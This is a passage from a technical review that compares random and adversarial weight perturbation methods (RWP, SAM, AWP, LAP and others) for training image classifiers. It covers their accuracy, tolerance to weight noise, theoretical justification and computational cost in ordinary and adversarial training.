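| RWP with both changes | 78.04 | 69.76 | 81.38 | 84.62 | 96.68 |

Compared with SGD on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, plain RWP gains 0.15 points and SAM gains 0.53. Li and colleagues give no standard deviations for ImageNet, so the 0.15-point gain could be due to chance. With both changes, RWP gains 1.42 points, more than twice as much as SAM.

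The benefit of plain RWP depends heavily on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it gained 2.11 points, close to SAM's 2.38, but on CIFAR-10 it gained no more than 0.01 points on any of the four networks tested. Wu and colleagues compared AWP with RWP in adversarial training only on CIFAR-10, so they may have tested random noise on a dataset where it helps unusually little. Repeating their comparison on CIFAR-100 would show whether the choice of dataset affected their result.

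Apart from its noise, mixed RWP has the advantage of using two different batches for each update, so the network sees twice as many images per update as with SGD or SAM. On CIFAR-100, using the same batch for both gradients lowered accuracy only from 81.38% to 81.14%. The additional images could matter more on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues trained for 90 epochs instead of 200 and describe networks as typically under-trained. They don't report an SGD baseline that also sees twice as many images, so the noise may not account for all of the 1.42 points.

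Li and colleagues also compared the loss landscapes on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with RWP looked flatter than SAM's along random directions, but had a much larger top eigenvalue and generalized worse. They suggest that the large noise may have over-smoothed the loss and prevented good convergence. Average-case flatness was again a poor guide to accuracy, although the comparison covers only a handful of training methods.

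### Which method gives more tolerance to weight noise?

Networks trained with SAM tolerate small random errors in their weights better than networks trained with RWP, even though RWP trains on random errors directly. Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and then added Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the largest weight in each filter. The table gives accuracy in percent for the best setting of each method. In the "ramped" columns, the perturbation starts at zero and grows quadratically to its maximum during training.

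| Noise at test time | SGD | RWP | SAM | RWP, ramped | SAM, ramped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31 | 78.96 | 81.15 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.65 | 79.12 | 78.26 | 79.49 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 76.26 | 76.82 | 77.00 | 77.13 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 71.04 | 66.51 | 72.43 | 68.11 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 61.36 | 53.61 | 65.27 | 60.24 |

SAM leads clearly at a noise level of 0.02, the two methods are about equal at 0.03, and RWP leads at higher levels. SAM's advantage at low noise comes from better generalization rather than a better fit to the training data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the SAM network had a higher training loss under noise of 0.02 than all but one of the RWP networks, but the best test accuracy.

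The first row conflicts with Li and colleagues' results. Without test noise, RWP reduced accuracy at every strength Jacobson and colleagues tried, while Li and colleagues found a gain of 2.11 points for the same architecture and dataset. The two groups scaled the noise differently, and Li and colleagues also increased it during training. That schedule probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because RWP with increasing noise still scored slightly below SGD (78.89% against 79.31%) in a simulation of analog hardware with small errors.

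SAM does poorly at high noise because it can't use large perturbations well. For RWP, the best training noise was larger than the test noise and rose with it. For SAM, the best radius barely changed as test noise rose, and the largest radius, 0.8, cut accuracy without test noise to 72.34%. Jacobson and colleagues link this to vanishing gradients. Large SAM steps quickly drive the weights into flat regions, where the gradient at the shifted weights is small, so training stagnates before the loss gets low. The gradients they measured were much smaller with SAM than with RWP, which fits this explanation.

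Ramping up the perturbation gives the network time to reduce its loss before the large steps begin. With a ramp, the best maximum radius for SAM rose from 0.3 to 1.0. But in a simulation of analog memory with large errors, ramping lowered SAM's best accuracy from 68.42% to 66.16% and raised RWP's slightly, from 73.96% to 74.33%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found other evidence that early perturbations matter little. On CIFAR-100, networks that switched from SAM to ordinary training within the first 70% of epochs generalized no better than networks that never used SAM. Using SAM only near the end gave a significant improvement. If AWP behaves the same way, a short warm-up should barely hurt its results.

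### What is it about the gradient direction that helps?

What matters in ordinary training is the gradient of the current batch. The steepest direction for the training set as a whole doesn't help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion distinguish two objectives that people often treat as one:

$$\text{whole set:}\;\;\min_w\max_{\|v\|\le r}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w+v),\qquad
\text{groups:}\;\;\min_w\;\mathbb E_G\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le r}\frac1m\sum_{i\in G}\ell_i(w+v)\Big].$$

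Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$ and $G$ is a group of $m$ images. The whole-set objective uses one shift for all training images, while the group objective uses a separate shift for each group.

One experiment compared ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. The weights were left unperturbed, perturbed with random noise, or shifted using the gradient, either for the whole training set or for each group of 128 examples. Random noise improved test accuracy marginally. Only the group shifts improved it substantially, so using the gradient does not guarantee a large gain.

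This result fits poorly with the PAC-Bayes justification of SAM and AWP. That justification replaces an average with a maximum, which loosens its bound. Taking a separate maximum for each group loosens the bound further, so it is loosest for group shifts, the only version that worked well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ruled out two explanations for the advantage of small groups:

- **A more accurate maximum.** A single gradient step does come closer to the maximum for small groups. For groups of 1,024 on CIFAR-10, a 100-step search found up to ten times the loss increase. But training with ten steps instead of one didn't improve generalization, and on CIFAR-10 it only halved the best radius, from 0.1 to 0.05.
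- **Batch normalization.** Smaller groups change the statistics that batch normalization uses, which can itself improve accuracy. Groups of 4 still helped in networks that used group normalization, which doesn't depend on the batch.

The ten-step test also suggests why extra steps barely helped AWP in Wu and colleagues' ablation. In ordinary training, at least, taking more steps finds perturbations with a higher loss, but training on them has no benefit.

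### Should the weight shift come from the same batch?

SAM loses nearly all its benefit if it computes the weight shift on one batch and the update on another. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-100, this change cut accuracy from 80.48% to 78.30%, close to plain SGD's 78.10%. They conclude that a shift chosen for one batch can become meaningless noise for another.

For example, suppose the loss on batch A depends only on the weight $w_1$, and the loss on batch B only on $w_2$. A gradient step for batch A changes $w_1$, which doesn't change the loss or gradient on batch B, so updating the weights with batch B afterward is just ordinary training. Real batches overlap more than this, but the closer their gradients are to perpendicular, the less a step for one affects the other.

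Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) split the batch gradient into two perpendicular parts in *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* to test which one SAM depends on. One part points along the gradient for the whole training set. The other, which they call stochastic gradient noise, is specific to the batch. Using only the full-gradient part lowered accuracy below plain SGD on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while using only the batch-specific part gave higher accuracy than SAM.

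The batch-specific "noise" points in a direction that raises the loss on the images used for the update, unlike RWP's noise, which is drawn at random. When Li, Zhou and colleagues computed the weight perturbation from a different random batch, most of SAM's improvement disappeared. Their result is evidence that choosing the direction helps when it is chosen for the current images rather than the whole dataset.

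Friendly SAM subtracts a running average of past gradients from the current gradient. The average stands in for the full gradient, which would take too long to compute at every step. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Friendly SAM reached 77.35% accuracy, compared with 77.14% for SAM and 76.62% for SGD. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it reached 81.29%, compared with 80.88% for SAM and 77.90% for SGD.

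These modest gains are not a clean test of the explanation. For the ResNet-18, the best running average gave the newest gradient a weight of 0.4, so it mostly reflected the last few batches of 128 images and was a poor estimate of the gradient over 50,000 images. Some results do fit the idea that the full-gradient part is harmful. Friendly SAM's advantage grew with the batch size, and doubling the radius on CIFAR-100 lowered its accuracy by about 1 point, compared with 2 for SAM.

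The reason small groups work is still not fully understood, according to *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems* (2024). Lower sharpness alone doesn't seem to explain it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that SAM with batches of 1,024 reached flatter minima than SGD with batches of 128, but had a higher test error on CIFAR-10 (6.80% against 6.17%).

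### Can random noise have the same effect in theory?

In at least one simple model, random noise and small-group SAM favour the same kind of solution. The model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient $\theta_j=a_j^2-b_j^2$ and adding the results. Training adjusts $a_j$ and $b_j$, and many values of these parameters fit the data perfectly.

Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, show that small Gaussian noise on $a_j$ and $b_j$ adds a penalty of

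$$2\sigma^2\sum_j c_j\,(a_j^2+b_j^2),$$

where $c_j$ is the mean square of input $j$. For a given $\theta_j$, the smallest possible value of $a_j^2+b_j^2$ is $|\theta_j|$, which occurs when either $a_j$ or $b_j$ is zero. Minimizing the noisy loss is therefore equivalent to penalizing $\sum_jc_j|\theta_j|$, a standard way to favour solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that SAM also favours sparse solutions on the same model, and that the effect is typically about $n$ times as strong when shifts are computed on single examples as when they are computed on the whole training set. In their simulation, the whole-set version generalized about as well as ordinary training, and the single-example version generalized much better.

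The noise becomes a problem in wide networks. Suppose the output is $\sum_ja_jb_jx$, with one term for each of $m$ hidden units. Adding independent noise to every $a_j$ and $b_j$ creates products of two noise terms, whose total variance, $m\sigma^4x^2$, grows without limit as the network gets wider. If only the $b_j$ are noisy, the variance is $\sigma^2x^2\sum_ja_j^2$, which stays bounded if the length of the vector $a$ does.

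Orvieto and colleagues perturb a single layer at each update. They report that, with minor adjustments to training, a range of shallow and deep networks generalized better with small noise applied this way than with ordinary gradient descent. Random weight perturbation (RWP) usually perturbs every layer at once, so its noise may do unnecessary harm.

Their analysis also narrows a concern drawn from *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, that random noise penalizes some curvature that isn't worth reducing. In a simple ReLU network, the output is linear in any single weight, except where a unit switches on or off. The part of the curvature outside the Gauss-Newton term therefore has zero trace, so small random noise doesn't penalize it on average. The concern still applies to networks with smooth activation functions, and possibly to those with batch normalization.

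### Which findings have counterparts in adversarial training?

Adversarial training experiments directly support two of these findings. Most of the others have only a loose counterpart, or none, in the experiments covered so far.

| Finding in ordinary training | Evidence from adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Plain random noise helps less than a gradient step | Wu and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10 |
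| Extra ascent steps don't help | Wu and colleagues found the same |
| Shifts for small groups work best | Yu and colleagues used part of each batch, but selected images by their loss |
| The shift and the update need the same batch | AWP uses the same batch, but Wu and colleagues report no test with different ones |
| Removing the full-gradient part helps | Li, Zhou and colleagues tested only ordinary training |
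| Mixed gradients and gradient history improve RWP | Li and colleagues tested only clean accuracy |
| Ramping up the perturbation helps | Some AWP code has a warm-up, but without a controlled comparison |
| Noise in one layer at a time avoids excess variance | Lin and colleagues varied the shift by layer, but moved all layers at once |

Mixed RWP is probably the most promising of these methods to try in adversarial training, because the noise-free gradient it adds addresses the poor fit to the training images that large noise caused in Wu and colleagues' experiments. It might not be enough, because if the noise had the same norm as the weight vector, halving the noisy part of each update would still leave a lot of noise.

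## What does each kind of perturbation cost?

AWP adds one forward and backward pass through the network to each update, and plain RWP adds none. The extra pass doubles the computation in ordinary training. In adversarial training with PGD-10, it adds only about 9%, because the attack on the images already takes ten passes.

### Counting passes

In a forward pass, the network computes its outputs and the loss. In a backward pass, the program computes the gradient. Here "pass" means one of each. Every attack step takes one pass, every AWP weight step takes one, and so does the update. With $K_1$ attack steps, $K_2$ weight steps and $A$ alternations, training with AWP takes

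$$A(K_1+K_2)+1$$

passes per batch, compared with $K_1+1$ without AWP. RWP also takes $K_1+1$, since the program has to compute the update gradient anyway and only does so at different weights. The figures below are arithmetic from these formulas, not measurements.

| Training | Passes with no weight perturbation or with plain RWP | Passes with AWP | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 100% |
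| Single-step adversarial | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 12 | 9% |
| PGD-10, ten weight steps | 11 | 21 | 91% |
| PGD-10, two alternations | 11 | 23 | 109% |

A second alternation adds a lot of computation because it repeats the whole PGD-10 attack. Neither ten weight steps nor a second alternation improved robustness much, so the default of one each is sensible. The loss-threshold version of AWP by Yu and colleagues takes up to ten weight steps, so it can need 75% more passes than plain AWP.

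AWP adds proportionally more computation with TRADES. The weight step and the update both use the clean images as well as the altered ones, so each takes about two passes. AWP therefore raises the total from about 12 passes to 14, or by 17%.

### Do measured times match the count?

The count agrees well with the published times for AWP and PGD. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a time overhead of about 8% for AWP with the default settings, close to the 9% in the table.

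Lin and colleagues timed several kinds of adversarial training on one RTX 4090 graphics card. An epoch took 11.0 seconds with single-step FGSM, 16.4 with PGD-2 and 59.1 with PGD-10. These methods need 2, 3 and 11 passes, so each additional pass took about 5.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues report no time for plain AWP, but single-step training with AWP needs three passes, the same as PGD-2, so an epoch should take about 16.4 seconds, or 49% more than with FGSM alone. Adding AWP to PGD-10 would add about 5.4 seconds, or 9%.

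In single-step training, a second attack step may be a better use of the third pass. At a bound of 16/255, PGD-2 reached 17.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FGSM with the original AWP fell to zero.

Pass counts are less reliable for comparing ordinary training with adversarial training. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports that an epoch of a ResNet-50 took 19.25 seconds with ordinary training and 123.85 seconds with PGD-20. That is 6.4 times as long, although PGD-20 uses 21 times as many passes. Work that doesn't depend on the number of passes, such as loading the images, may explain the difference. If it explains all of it, each pass added about 5.2 seconds to an epoch and the other work took about 14. An extra pass would then add 27% to the time of an ordinary epoch, instead of the 100% implied by the pass count, and 4% to the time of a PGD-20 epoch. Two measurements aren't enough to confirm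 this, and the two programs may have differed in other ways.

The choice of attack can affect training time about as much as AWP does. *A2* (2022), which replaces PGD with a learned attacker, reports that AWP training on a WideResNet-34 takes 920 seconds per epoch with PGD and 970 with the learned attacker, or 5% more. It gives no time for the same training without AWP. Its attack timings support the assumption that each attack step takes about the same time, since PGD took 19.75 seconds for one step, 147.09 for ten and 287.76 for twenty.

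### The Taylor method takes longer than AWP

Jin and colleagues measured the time and memory of their Taylor-expansion method on a WideResNet-34-10, using one A100 graphics card and batches of 128 images. The hours for a full run are calculated from their times per epoch.

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Hours for 200 epochs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1,666 | 93 | 12.9 GB |
| With first-order term | 2,161 | 120 | 20.6 GB |
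| With both terms | 2,362 | 131 | 26.4 GB |

The Taylor method's first- and second-order terms together add about 39 hours to the TRADES run. AWP would add about 15 hours to the same run, estimated from the pass count, and it raised robust accuracy more on this network. Most of the Taylor method's gain came from the first-order term, so leaving out the second-order term saves 11 hours and 5.8 GB and gives up little of that gain. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the increases in time and memory are significant and plan to reduce them.

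### Memory, tuning and repeated draws

**Memory** matters little in choosing between plain RWP and AWP. Both have to restore the original weights after the update, so the program keeps either the shift or a copy of the weights. The WideResNet-34 in *A2* has about 46 million weights, which take up 185 MB at four bytes each. That is 1.4% of the memory that Jin and colleagues measured for TRADES on a similar network. AWP code that computes the shift in a second network also stores that network's gradients, which take another 185 MB. With RWP, the program could store only the random seed and draw the same noise again to subtract it. History-guided RWP also stores a running sum of squared gradients for each weight.

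Tuning can require far more computation than the weight step. One additional PGD-10 training run takes as many passes as AWP adds in eleven runs of the same length. A method with a narrow or unknown range of useful perturbation sizes therefore takes a lot of computation to tune, even if it adds no time to each update.

AWP is fairly easy to tune. Wu and colleagues found notable gains for both plain AT and TRADES with $\gamma$ between 0.001 and 0.005, although the best value differed between the two. They found no perturbation size at which RWP clearly helped, so anyone who wants to try it in adversarial training would have to search again, and two or three trial runs would use many times the compute that RWP saves over AWP.

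LAP, the layer-aware method of Lin and colleagues, is harder to tune than AWP. With one version of FGSM, they set LAP's strength to 0.002 for attacks of size 8/255 and 0.3 for attacks of size 32/255, a 150-fold difference. LAP's low time per epoch doesn't include the time spent searching for these values.

RWP takes fewer passes than AWP only when it uses a single noise draw per batch. With two draws, PGD-10 training takes 12 passes, the same as AWP, if the program averages the update gradient over both draws and uses the same altered images for each. If it attacks the images separately for each draw, training takes 22 passes.

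Early stopping can widen the gap in computation between plain AT and AWP. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, plain AT reached its best robust accuracy at epoch 103 of 200. Stopping there takes 103 × 11 = 1,133 passes for each batch of training images, while 200 epochs of AWP take 2,400. If AWP needs all 200 epochs to reach its best result, it takes about twice as much computation as plain AT with early stopping, rather than 9% more. In practice the difference would be somewhat smaller, because a developer has to train past the best epoch to recognize it.

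### Which gradients can run in parallel?

SAM has to compute its two gradients in sequence, because the first determines the weights at which the program computes the second. Mixed RWP also needs two gradients, but neither depends on the other. Li and colleagues compare the methods with ordinary SGD:

| Method | Computation | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | 2× | 2× |
| RWP, plain or history-guided | 1× | 1× |
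| Mixed RWP, with or without gradient history | 2× | 1× |

The last row assumes enough hardware to compute both gradients at once. On a single, fully occupied graphics card, training would still take twice as long, and someone who rents hardware by the hour would pay for two cards. Mixed RWP therefore saves time compared with SAM but doesn't reduce the total computation. Only plain and history-guided RWP reduce both time and computation.

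SAM normally computes its two gradients one after the other, but Xie, Pethick and Cevher (2024), in *SAMPa*, modified it so that the two can run in parallel. This makes it twice as fast if communication between the devices takes negligible time. They report that the modified method consistently outperforms SAM on image and language tasks, so in ordinary training the parallel gradients of mixed RWP are no longer a clear advantage.

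In PGD-10 training, computing the last two gradients in parallel would save very little time, because the ten attack steps on a batch must still run one after another. If mixed RWP used the same altered images for both gradients, it would need 12 passes, and running the last two in parallel would reduce the time to that of 11 passes. If it used a separately attacked batch for each gradient, it would need 22 passes, and could finish in the time of 11 only with twice the hardware.

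### Cheaper ways to choose an adversarial shift

Most methods that compute adversarial weight shifts more efficiently are designed for ordinary training, where the extra pass increases computation the most. They compute the shift less often, use fewer images or weights, or replace the gradient with a quantity the program already has.

Some methods save computation by perturbing the weights less often. LookSAM computes a new SAM gradient only every fifth step and reuses parts of it in between, according to *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025). The same paper criticizes fixed intervals for ignoring how important the SAM gradient is at different points in training. Other methods apply SAM at random steps or use the shape of the loss landscape to decide when to apply it.

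A five-step interval saves a smaller share of the computation when training takes more passes per step. If we ignore the work of reusing old gradients, the average number of passes per step falls from 2 to 1.2 in ordinary training (a 40% reduction), from 3 to 2.2 in single-step adversarial training (27%), and from 12 to 11.2 in PGD-10 training (7%).

Some methods reduce computation by using fewer images or perturbing fewer weights. ESAM perturbs only a subset of the weights and computes the gradient on the images that contribute most to sharpness. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) selects whole layers to perturb. It usually chose layers near the output, probably because their gradients were larger. A backward pass starts at the output, so it can stop early if the first layers' gradients aren't needed. The method was about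 as accurate as perturbing every layer and processed considerably more images per second.

This saving might not apply to methods like LAP, which perturbs the early layers the most. Computing a gradient for the first layer requires a backward pass through the entire network, so skipping the later layers would save little.

**A shift without a new gradient.** Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, use a running average of the weights, $\bar w$, to choose the direction. They compute the update gradient at

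$$\bar w+r\,\frac{w-\bar w}{\|w-\bar w\|},$$

and apply it to the current weights $w$. The program needs no extra pass but has to store $\bar w$. In their tests with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, $r=2$ gave the highest accuracy, 82.34%, and they then used this value in all their other experiments to avoid tuning it for each one.

*EMASAM* reports better accuracy than SAM across several networks and datasets. However, it also uses the averaged weights for prediction, which often improves accuracy by itself, so the shift may not account for the whole gain. The result is also somewhat at odds with the evidence that SAM needs a shift computed from the current batch, because $\bar w$ depends on many earlier batches. The experiments use ordinary training, so they don't show whether this kind of shift can replace AWP's in adversarial training.

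In single-step adversarial training, LAP gets its image and weight gradients from the same backward pass, so it needs only two passes per batch. An epoch took 11.8 seconds, 7% more than FGSM without weight perturbation. When Lin and colleagues used a separate pass for the weight shift, training was slower and accuracy under AutoAttack rose by only 0.03 points, while clean accuracy fell by 5.74 points.

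### Where is the saving from random noise large enough to matter?

The saving matters most in ordinary training, particularly on large datasets. In the time SAM takes to train for 100 epochs, RWP can train for about 200 if every pass takes equally long. The extra epochs help most when a network has not finished learning, which Li and colleagues say is typical on ImageNet. For a developer with a fixed compute budget, a useful comparison therefore tests SAM against both an RWP run with the same number of epochs and a longer one.

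In single-step adversarial training, RWP needs a third fewer passes than AWP, but it loses most of that advantage when compared with LAP. Replacing LAP's gradient with random noise could save at most 0.8 of its 11.8 seconds per epoch, and the random version was less robust.

With PGD-10, RWP saves one of AWP's twelve passes. The computation for 200 epochs of AWP is enough for 218 epochs of RWP, but 18 more epochs are unlikely to help once robust overfitting has begun. A developer who needs to save that much time could shorten the adversarial part of training instead. *Ignition Phase* proposes starting with ordinary training. Replacing the first 10 of 100 adversarial epochs with ordinary ones cut total training time by 8.45%, about as much as AWP adds.
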